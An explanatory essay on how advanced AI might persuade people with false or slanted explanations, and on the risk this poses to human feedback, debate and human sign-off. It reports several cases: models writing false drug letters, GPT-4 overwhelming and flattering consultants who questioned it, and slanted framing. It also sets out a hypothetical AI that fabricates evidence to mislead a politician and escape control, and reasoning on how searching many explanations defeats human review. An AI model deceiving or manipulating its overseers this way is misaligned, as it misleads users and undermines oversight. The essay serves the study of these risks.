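# How advanced AI could persuade people with false explanations, and what this means for AI debate

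## What it means for an explanation to persuade without being true

People increasingly ask AI systems for answers and get reasons along with them. AI safety researchers worry that a capable AI able to predict how a person thinks could choose an explanation because the person will accept it, whether or not it is true. False explanations could also distort training, which relies partly on human judgments of what AI systems write. As that work gets harder to check, those judgments depend more on the explanations.

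A patient who takes Tylenol for a sore knee might ask a chatbot for something gentler. The chatbot might recommend acetaminophen (the American name for paracetamol) on the grounds that it lacks the coating agent that makes Tylenol hard on the liver. This explanation sounds clear and confident, but it is wrong because acetaminophen is the active ingredient in Tylenol. A patient who thinks they are two different drugs may well take both, and too much acetaminophen damages the liver. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a real case of harm from bad chatbot advice, in which a user was hospitalized with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following ChatGPT's advice on cutting down salt.

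Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested a case close to the Tylenol one. They picked 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, and asked five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write persuasive letters saying that one version had new side effects and that people should switch to the other. In the main requests, one for each drug, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter all 50 times. The most resistant model, Llama3-70B, refused 21 times. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so ignorance doesn't explain the results. When the prompt said they could refuse and reminded them to recall which names belong together, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and named the error in 47 of 50 cases. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots.

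### Four properties of an explanation

Suppose an AI explains its answer about a drug to a patient. The explanation is true if what it says about the drug is correct, and faithful if it reports what actually led the AI to its answer. It is understandable if the patient can follow it, and persuasive if she ends up believing it. An explanation is false if the reason it gives for a fact, an answer or a decision is untrue or leaves out what matters.

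The Tylenol answer is understandable and persuasive without being true, but the patient cannot tell whether it is also faithful. The chatbot may have relied on a mistaken link between the brand name and liver damage, in which case the explanation is wrong about the drug but faithful to how the chatbot reached its answer. Or her question, which assumed that something gentler existed, may have led the chatbot to name something and then add the coating agent as a reason. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the cause is clear enough. The models wrote the letters because they were asked to, but the letters gave side effects as the reason.

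Each property can turn up alone, as in these imagined reasons for the switch.

| Reason the chatbot gives | The one property it has |
|---|---|
| "N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide costs less unbranded." The patient cannot follow this and shrugs it off, and price played no part in the advice. | True |
| A printout of the internal numbers behind the advice, which encode a mistaken link between Tylenol and liver damage. | Faithful |
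| "Tylenol stops working on Tuesdays." | Understandable |
| "Its hepatic first-pass kinetics spare the glutathione reserve." This is false and had no part in the advice, and the patient, though lost, is impressed. | Persuasive |

The gap between faithful and persuasive explanations has received the most study. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call explanations that convince people "plausible" and describe how a system can produce them with no guarantee that they are faithful. Developers add a separate component to write explanations and train it on ones that people wrote. The component learns to give reasons that sound good, but these need not reflect the computation behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a judge reading a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation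 of how the model reached it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They argue that testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. In their example, a program highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers, yet every explanation would misreport what the model had done. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness.

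Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, but this may not solve the problem. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that such text can be a valid derivation of the answer without being the computation that produced it, and can omit factors that influenced the result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes testing for faithfulness as an open problem.

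### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

People explain things to teach, to check what someone else has understood, to assign blame, or to justify themselves. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) therefore treats persuasiveness as an incentive of the explainer rather than a quality of the explanation. If an AI system's goal is to persuade, its interests can conflict with the listener's.

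*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. A chatbot that tells the patient what is in the tablets and how many are safe persuades her rationally. One that plays on her dread of liver disease until she stops thinking manipulates her, even if she ends up believing nothing false. The story about the coating agent would be deception.

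It is unclear whether an honest mistake counts. The 2024 definition depends on how an output is likely to affect the user, so a misrepresentation can qualify even if nobody intended it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, describes both manipulation and deception as deliberate. Philosophers also disagree on a similar point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Some hold that a manipulator must believe the reasons they offer are bad, while others hold that the reasons only need to be bad in fact.

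Intention is hard to establish in a machine. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking instead at which outcomes a system's behaviour favours and what it internally represents as true. The paper compares the probability a model assigns to a statement with what the model then asserts. Its index is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. A value near 0 means that the model's assertions either follow its beliefs or systematically contradict them, as in lying. A value near 1 means that its beliefs make almost no difference to what it asserts, which the paper calls bullshit, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A patient given a false explanation is equally misinformed whether the model is mistaken, lying or indifferent to the truth, but better medical knowledge would correct the model's mistakes without making it less indifferent.

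Another disagreement is over whether manipulation must be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. That description fits the coating agent, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, since the target usually sees what is going on. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, some as trickery and some as pressure, and no definition is generally accepted. For explanations, the workable distinction is between giving people reasons they can examine and changing their minds by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness in their reasoning. But El-Sayed and colleagues admit that this distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise while shaming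 the client's body.

The hardest cases contain no false statements. Suppose the chatbot tells the patient that acetaminophen is available without a prescription, that millions of people take it and that it costs less than Tylenol. All of this is true, but she wrongly concludes that acetaminophen is a different drug from Tylenol. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues call this paltering, which they define as actively making truthful statements to create a mistaken impression. They distinguish it from stating falsehoods and from merely failing to disclose something.

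Some framing is inevitable, but that does not rule out manipulation. Anyone explaining something must choose what to mention and in what order. A surgeon, for example, must describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, or give one figure before the other, and some evidence suggests that patients more readily accept the operation when they hear about survival. Some writers infer that because framing is inevitable, deliberately choosing a framing cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this inference by comparing framing to riding a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who shoves a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The comparison does not settle which deliberate framings are wrong.

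Language models slant true facts when given a reason to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model set-ups six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, in each of 160 invented scenarios from health care, finance and six other fields. Each model summarised the facts twice, once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The institution's goal hardly changed which facts appeared, and for GPT-5.4 the balance did not shift at all. The models changed the order of the facts and, above all, the wording, as when a maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900". A second model scored each fact as +1 if its wording favoured the institution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it went against the institution. The average score was 0.15 to 0.30 higher in the summaries written for the institution than in the neutral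 ones, depending on which model wrote them. This makes it harder to catch false explanations by looking for errors and gaps, because a reader who checked these summaries would usually find every fact in place.

### Mental models and the limits of reasoning

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. The patient may think each painkiller has its own recipe, some harsher than others. Much of the coating agent's appeal is that it fits this picture. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on explanation, stresses the importance of common ground, which is what the explainer and listener both already understand. A good explainer builds on common ground and leaves out what the listener knows, so explaining well takes some understanding of the listener's mind.

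An AI's user model is what the system has learned or inferred about how a particular person thinks, what they know and what they will accept. Tailoring means using that model to choose the content or style of a message. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky of the six mechanisms of persuasion they examine, because there is nothing wrong with telling a hurried traveller that the train is fast and an environmentalist that it is clean. They add that the same knowledge makes other methods more effective. A system could, for example, aim frightening messages at someone prone to anxiety. They also count failing to adapt as a fault, because arguing in technical terms that the listener cannot follow is, in their view, manipulation masquerading as rational persuasion.

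Several limits on human reasoning would make a false explanation more persuasive, whether or not anyone tailors it. Working memory, which holds and combines information from moment to moment, has room for only a handful of items. The patient can examine one sentence about a coating agent, but by the end of a twenty-step argument she would have to take the early steps on trust. People are also prone to belief bias, which means they judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. "Drugs that harm the liver carry a warning; Tylenol carries a warning; so Tylenol harms the liver" is a bad argument because drugs carry warnings for many reasons, but someone who already distrusts Tylenol may not notice. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. If the patient hears first that Tylenol is the harsher drug, a pharmacist's later correction may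 only partly change her mind.

Readers also mistake some features of a text for quality. They tend to take a long answer for a careful one, and jargon can mislead them in a similar way. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,698 participants, in which jargon made scientific explanations more satisfying to laypeople but less comprehensible. The participants assumed that the unfamiliar words filled gaps in the explanations. They judged poor explanations full of jargon less generously after trying to produce an explanation of their own.

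People still have some ability to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, and a confident tone made little difference. Still, between 11% and 36% of them, depending on the scenario, judged the inaccurate advice to be accurate. The survey was small, and the researchers, not clinicians, decided what counted as accurate. It also did not measure the truth advantage, which is how much better true claims persuade than false ones when both are argued with equal skill. Nobody had tried to make the inaccurate advice as convincing as the accurate advice.

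### Why supervisors come to depend on explanations

These weaknesses matter to developers because of how they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces answers and people rate them. Developers use the ratings to build a program that scores any given answer by predicting how much a person would approve of it. They then adjust the model over many rounds so that it produces answers that score higher. In a variant called RLAIF, another AI rates the answers.

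This procedure never directly checks whether an answer is true. If the raters know no pharmacology and prefer the crisp answer about the coating agent to a hesitant correct one, the model becomes slightly more likely to write crisp answers about coating agents, though nobody intended this. El-Sayed and colleagues see this as a limit on using human feedback to train manipulation away, since raters may not notice that an answer manipulates them and may even score it higher for doing so. Asking people to rate the explanations as well doesn't solve the problem if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that human judgment of an explanation measures how plausible it is.

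So far, the raters can check the answer themselves, just as the patient can read the ingredients on the box. Suppose instead that an AI recommends a new drug after analysing thousands of trial records, and nobody on the team can redo the analysis. The supervisors could wait years to see how patients fare, but more likely they will ask the AI why it recommends the drug and decide based on whether its reasons seem sound. The explanation is then most of the evidence they have, so they end up rewarding whatever makes it convincing.

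Scalable oversight means supervising an AI on tasks that its supervisors cannot fully check themselves. Most methods use other AI systems, for example to write critiques of an answer before a person rates it. In debate, two AIs argue about an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides who wins. The verdict serves as a training reward or helps with a decision. Debate's proponents hope that each AI will expose falsehoods in the other's case that the judge would have missed alone.

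## The case that a capable AI could make people believe false explanations

Debate, AI-written critiques and ordinary human ratings all rest on the assumption that hearing an AI's reasons helps a person judge its answer. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts this will hold for advanced systems. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defends two claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

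### Yampolskiy's two claims

Unexplainability is the claim that, for some decisions, an AI cannot give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. The two definitions are nearly the same, but the arguments for unexplainability start from what the AI can include in an explanation, while those for incomprehensibility start from what a person can understand.

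Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages. It computes each decision using many numerical weights learned in training. Suppose it uses a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would list all hundred along with the weights, and the applicant would learn nothing useful from it. So the system might name only the one or two facts that counted most. That explanation is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed, and the top one or two alone might have led to a different decision. The problem is worse with billions of weights, because a complete explanation would be a useless copy of the model and a summary short enough to follow would leave out even more.

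Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, which makes it a form of lossless compression. But no lossless method can shorten every message. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so at least two of the N-digit strings would share the same short version, and a reader could not tell which of them it stood for. If every decision corresponds to some string, then some decisions have no shorter explanation that loses nothing. An AI could make only decisions that have short explanations, but Yampolskiy objects that it would then pass over better decisions, which may itself be unsafe.

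Some strings can't be compressed, but that doesn't show that any decision that matters to a patient or a borrower is one of them, and many loan refusals probably depend on two or three facts. Complete accuracy is also a very strict standard. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and ask instead how faithful it is. A summary that captures most of the reasons for a decision may be enough for a borrower. Still, the gap between accurate and understandable explanations plausibly widens as decisions get more complex.

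In the argument for incomprehensibility, an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was right. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. But proofs can be any length, and human short-term memory holds only about seven items. Yampolskiy notes that a neural network could in principle be converted into a giant decision tree of "if" statements, which people could read without understanding. He also says that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 are beyond people, because nobody has ever scored that high, and he suspects that the practical limit is much lower. The argument about length doesn't depend on that number, which is hard to interpret because IQ tests rank people against one another and do not measure how difficult ideas are.

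People often have to explain things to someone who cannot follow the full truth, as when a small child asks where babies come from. An adult can greatly simplify the truth by mentioning a seed and an egg, or tell a simple story about a stork that is unrelated to the truth. Yampolskiy calls this second kind of explanation a lie. The adult can also answer so technically that the child understands none of it but thinks they got an answer. Yampolskiy thinks the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and adults would be at least as large as the gap between adults and children.

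In a few sentences on deliberate deception, Yampolskiy writes that advanced AIs could without much difficulty give their users "highly believable lies". They could use what they know about human behaviour and thinking, tailor explanations to a particular person's mental capacity, and perhaps exploit that person's limitations. He considers this a significant safety issue and is surprised that anyone would propose making human users the targets of competing explanations from AIs, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had done the year before in their proposal for AI debate. He does not argue for this objection or discuss whether competition between the AIs might protect the user. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) later reached the broader conclusion that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer.

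Even if Yampolskiy is right that some accurate explanations are beyond us, an AI could still give an honest simplification, like an adult who tells a child that babies come from a seed and an egg. We would need a reason to expect the AI to choose a false explanation instead, like the story that storks bring babies.

### Choosing explanations for acceptance

Suppose an AI earns a reward whenever a user accepts its explanation, and suppose it can predict what that user will accept. The explanation that serves it best is then

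e* = the explanation e with the highest P(this user accepts e).

An AI that chooses the explanation most likely to make a user accept its answer will favor true explanations only to the extent that the user accepts them more readily than false ones. If the answer is wrong, no true explanation supports it, so any explanation that would persuade the user to accept it is false or misleading.

Even a user who is quite hard to fool may be at risk. Suppose she has only a 1% chance of accepting any given false explanation. An AI that offered her one at random would almost always fail. But if the AI can first test 500 independent candidates against an accurate model of her, the chance that she would reject all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The AI therefore has about a 99% chance of finding at least one she would accept, and on average it finds five. With 69 candidates, it has an even chance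 of finding at least one. She never sees the rejected candidates, so the exchange looks to her like a single good answer.

Searching also reduces the advantage that true explanations have. Suppose the same user has a 20% chance of accepting any given true explanation and a 1% chance of accepting any given false one. If the AI shows her one explanation chosen at random, she is twenty times as likely to accept it if it is true. If the AI searches 500 true and 500 false explanations, it is almost certain to find a true one that she would accept and 99% certain to find a false one. There may also be more false explanations to search, because there are usually more ways to be wrong about something than to be right.

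Human persuaders search too, as when a salesperson tries one pitch after another, but coming up with pitches takes effort. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz looks for a theoretical explanation of why people have found persuasion hard to produce, and analyses it as a mathematical problem that humans and AI systems both face. The paper is motivated by the concern that AI could let governments and firms manipulate beliefs at virtually no cost. If an AI can generate candidates with almost no effort, it could search through many more than 500.

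The 99% figure depends on assumptions that real cases will only partly meet. The candidates have to be independent, so that the user rejecting one doesn't change the chance that she would accept another. Five hundred rewordings of the same ten ideas are closer to ten candidates than to 500, and with ten candidates the AI succeeds only about 10% of the time. Candidates can also fail to be independent because of what the user knows. Suppose nine users in ten can check the claim for themselves and would accept no false explanation of it, while the tenth has a 10% chance of accepting any given one. The average chance of acceptance is still 1%, but the AI can now succeed with at most one user in ten, however many candidates it searches. This is probably the most important qualification, because it means the argument is strong mainly where people can't check the claim.

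The user model also has to be accurate. Suppose it correctly passes every explanation the user would accept but also wrongly passes 5% of those she would reject. Out of 500 candidates, it would then pass about five that work and 25 that don't, so an explanation picked from that group would have roughly one chance in six of working. That is about seventeen times the 1% chance it would have if the model carried no information about her. If the AI gets to try again after a failure, it learns something about her, but she may also become suspicious.

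Finally, something must make the AI search for explanations that people will accept, such as a goal of its own, an instruction or a reward in training. Instructions alone can make a large difference. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the prompt told them to give only accurate information, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. This is encouraging for models that can tell which of their claims are accurate and that follow the instruction. It is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to favour convincing explanations without tracking whether they are true.

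### Intent, reward for approval and simplification

An AI can give a misleading explanation without wanting to deceive anyone. Suppose the mortgage system refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode.

The system might mislead her on purpose. If it has a goal that the truth would obstruct, such as preventing appeals against refusals, it could predict that she would contest a refusal based on her postcode and tell her instead that her debts are too high. To do this, it must have such a goal, in some sense register the real reason, and know enough about her to choose a substitute. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, considers two ways AIs might come to have such goals. A hostile state could tamper with the training data to give a model secret loyalties, or a model could turn out to seek power for itself.

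Training an AI to win people's approval can produce the same sentence about her debts, even if the AI has no such goal. Suppose the developers had applicants rate the explanations they received. Debt is a familiar reason for refusal and seems reasonable, so applicants would rate explanations that mention it highly, and training would make those explanations more common whether or not debt affected the decision. The search for persuasive explanations happens during training, across thousands of raters, so the system doesn't have to test 500 candidates while the applicant waits. It also doesn't need an explicit model of her, because it has learned what people like her tend to accept. The result would resemble what Liang and colleagues call bullshit, or indifference to the truth.

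An honest explanation can also mislead by simplifying too much. Suppose now that the postcode was only one of many influences and that her debts and income were the two largest. The system truthfully reports those two. She concludes that paying off her debts would get her the loan, spends two years doing so, and is refused again because of the 98 facts the explanation left out. This error comes from the gap Yampolskiy describes, and a well-meaning human loan officer could easily cause it too.

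In practice these causes combine. An AI that simplifies must choose what to leave out, and if it learned to make that choice from users' approval, its simplifications will favour what users like to hear. The 2026 forum post suggests that AI persuasion will often consist of highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, without outright lies, though its author admits to not defending this very strongly. The summaries that Giannouris and colleagues collected showed a related slant, mostly in wording.

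Distinguishing the causes still matters because they call for different remedies. A developer who suspects intentional deception would want to compare what the model internally represents as true with what it tells people. This comparison would do little about an oversimplification, where the model may sincerely report the largest influences. Letting the applicant ask what would have happened if her debts had been lower would help more. If the cause is reward, the developer has to change what raters approve of or stop relying on their approval. A test showing that a model has no intention to deceive would therefore not show that its explanations are safe to rely on.

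### When approval stops being evidence

Training on human feedback works only as long as raters approve of good answers more often than bad ones, because only then is approval evidence that an answer is good. As the AI gets better at finding explanations that raters accept, they come to approve of wrong answers about as often as right ones. Developers would see approval rise throughout, even as the ratings became less and less informative about correctness.

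*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this to a plan that many AI researchers take seriously, which is to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Much of that research consists of fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a set of experiments implies, where no clear test shows who is right. The paper states that when such tasks are hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness", and concludes that training directly on human feedback will not be enough. Researchers cannot measure alignment itself, so they measure stand-ins for it, such as a model's scores on honesty tests, and someone has to judge what the results mean. If AI agents make that judgment and explain it persuasively, a systematic error could pass through every review.

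*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that we can't count on raters learning to mark down answers that discourage scrutiny, because what users prefer is not a good guide to how well they are overseeing the system. It cites evidence that users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs that give them confidence, even when these make them less sceptical and more inclined to rely on the AI too much. It adds that developers are moving towards RLAIF and towards training models on their own outputs, which further weakens human feedback as a way to correct errors. An AI rater might know more pharmacology than a human one and catch the mistake about Tylenol, but it would also have to be harder to mislead than the people it replaces.

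Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, draw a more constructive conclusion from similar premises. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that developers depend on human judgment at every stage of alignment training. People curate the data, supply the preferences that models learn from, audit the finished systems and oversee them at work. Yet researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the psychology of these judgments. The paper, published in 2026, names five bottlenecks in human supervision:

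- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- verification limited by the supervisor's expertise

Disagreement about values would be a problem even if every explanation were true. The other four problems each make false explanations harder to detect. A supervisor short of time reads the summary and skips the evidence. A supervisor who struggles to imagine what the AI would have done in other circumstances cannot easily tell whether its stated reason was the real one, because that depends on whether the AI would have decided differently without that reason. And a supervisor who lacks the expertise to check an answer has to judge it by how good the reasons sound.

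*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, gives examples of the biases they have in mind. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. Anchoring skews their numerical estimates. People also satisfice, meaning they stop looking once they find something good enough. The proposal holds that these biases contaminate the feedback that developers use to train current AI systems, and notes that psychologists have rarely studied them in judgments of open-ended text. Satisficing seems especially relevant to explanations, because a rater who stops at the first acceptable reason will not keep looking for the true one.

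Irving, who helped invent debate, is also an author of *AI alignment is a human problem*. He and his colleagues want methods that amplify human supervision, so that it stays reliable when AI systems work beyond unaided human expertise. Yampolskiy and the institute's researchers would agree that a training method is only as good as the judgments that go into it. But Yampolskiy treats human limits as a barrier that no method will remove, while the institute's researchers treat them as something to measure and compensate for.

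### Human sign-off

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions often keep a "human in the loop", a person who has to approve what the AI recommends. Suppose that one in ten of the bridge designs an AI proposes is unsound, and that an engineer, after reading the AI's explanations, approves 90% of the sound designs and 10% of the unsound ones. Only about 1.2% of the designs she approves are then unsound. If the AI's explanations become persuasive enough that she also approves 90% of the unsound designs, that figure rises to 10%, the same as it would be without her. The only outward sign would be that she approves 90 designs in every hundred instead of 82.

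The same reasoning applies to a doctor who approves a treatment plan based on an AI's summary of the trials. Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard, recalls pharmaceutical executives who saw no great problem with AI in their companies because there were "humans in the loop". He and his colleagues studied what happened when professionals tried to check a model's work by questioning it, and they call what they found "persuasion bombing".

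Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and GPT-4's replies, and categorised the persuasive tactics in the replies. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the total as 244 consultants, so the 72 were probably the ones who tried to validate what GPT-4 told them.

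When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and information to support it. The abstract of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes users receiving large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, enough to overwhelm them and lead them to override their own expert judgment. If the consultant kept pushing, GPT-4 apologised, offered flattery and gave assurances about its effort and openness, but kept its original conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and attempts at rapport. One reply apologised for the confusion and then said that the consultant seemed not to have provided any financial data. Others told consultants that they were right, or used "we" as if GPT-4 and the consultant were partners.

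The researchers sort these tactics into ethos, logos and pathos, the ancient Greek terms for appeals to the speaker's credibility, to logic and to emotion. More important for oversight, the consultants were doing what supervisors are supposed to do. Asking for justification is a sensible way to check a colleague's work, because an honest colleague may find the mistake while answering. But according to the study, asking GPT-4 for justification produced more forceful persuasion. Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, another of the researchers, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised."

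That goes well beyond what one task with one model can support. Downes (2026), a Canadian commentator on learning and technology, objects that the researchers studied the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old, and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because if GPT-4's recommendation was defensible, we would want it to answer a challenge with more evidence, as we would want any adviser to do. Downes remarks that a business student might do the same in front of a professor. Walsh reports that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions "even when they were wrong", which is the behaviour that matters, but it may be hard to say which suggestions were wrong when the choice was between fictitious clothing brands. Walsh also describes the tactics GPT-4 used without giving a figure for how often they changed a consultant's mind.

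The study doesn't show why GPT-4 behaved this way either. Lifshitz blames a design meant to increase adoption and "stickiness", which would mean GPT-4 was rewarded for approval, but the researchers observed its conversations, not its training. The results could have occurred without GPT-4 having a detailed model of each consultant or intending to deceive. Whatever the cause, the study supports checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers instead of confident narratives, and having separate AI systems critique the output during the work.

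False explanations are more dangerous when a developer is deciding whether to release a new AI model. A bad clothing investment eventually shows up in the accounts and the company can change course, but a developer that releases a dangerous model may not get a second attempt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people intended, before anybody catches the mistake, and that this could be catastrophic. The paper also notes that correlated evidence is hard to add up. Ten reports that a model is safe look like strong support, but if the same AI wrote all ten, they may share the same error, and a supervisor who finds each of them convincing has learned much less than she thinks.

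### Losing the means to notice

Outside the laboratory, people usually discover that a source is unreliable by catching it in a mistake. Yampolskiy warns at the end of his 2019 paper that if people get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanations, they will not be able to tell when it starts giving wrong or manipulative answers. But users who always get an explanation may be no better protected if the AI can fit its explanations to the listener, as the same paper says it can, and they will probably feel safer.

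*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* illustrates this with a story about a busy politician whose AI wants to convince her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The AI tells her this in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, and she receives a think tank report with graphs showing that his foreign policy advice was misguided, as well as letters from constituents about an issue he told her to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. When she asks it for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available. She also remembers that she once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

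Her trust in the AI is understandable. The forum post lists several influences on what people believe, including how useful a source has been, what colleagues and authorities think, how often they hear a claim and whether it fits what they already believe. A capable AI that she consults every day could affect nearly all of these, and most would lead her to trust it even if it had never tried to persuade her of anything. Relying on it has been useful, and politicians who double-check everything will be slower than rivals who don't. The false claim comes in the same form as hundreds of true ones, so she has no particular reason to check it. According to the post, people's own efforts to seek the truth are the hardest of these influences to exploit, but most officials probably won't make the effort.

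This thought experiment is not evidence that such an AI exists. Its author assumes that an AI is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, that different AIs may collude, and that nobody has put safeguards in place. Even then, the author claims only that the AI could convince people of "slightly crazy" things, like distrusting the adviser. The author does not argue that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that it would need to. This limit is consistent with the fact that searching for a persuasive explanation fails when the listener can check the claim unaided. The politician could check the claim about her adviser, for instance by talking to him, but only if it occurred to her to doubt it.

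If an AI could make officials or the staff of the company that built it believe false explanations, it would not need force to escape human control. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the fear that an AI that could not yet act in the world on its own could convince people to act for it. Tadepalli does not dispute that AI is extremely persuasive in experiments, but argues that this has not carried over to the real world.

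## The case that people are harder to mislead than experiments suggest

Other sceptics share Tadepalli's doubt about AI persuasion outside experiments. How much that doubt matters depends on what the experiments found, and on whether a person supervising an AI is more like a voter or a study participant.

### The results the sceptics have to answer

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.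 A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade people with information.

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

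| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

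The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well.

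In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the study oversells this result, because people may treat pennies from a bonus differently from real donations. The canvassers also had to type every message, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text.

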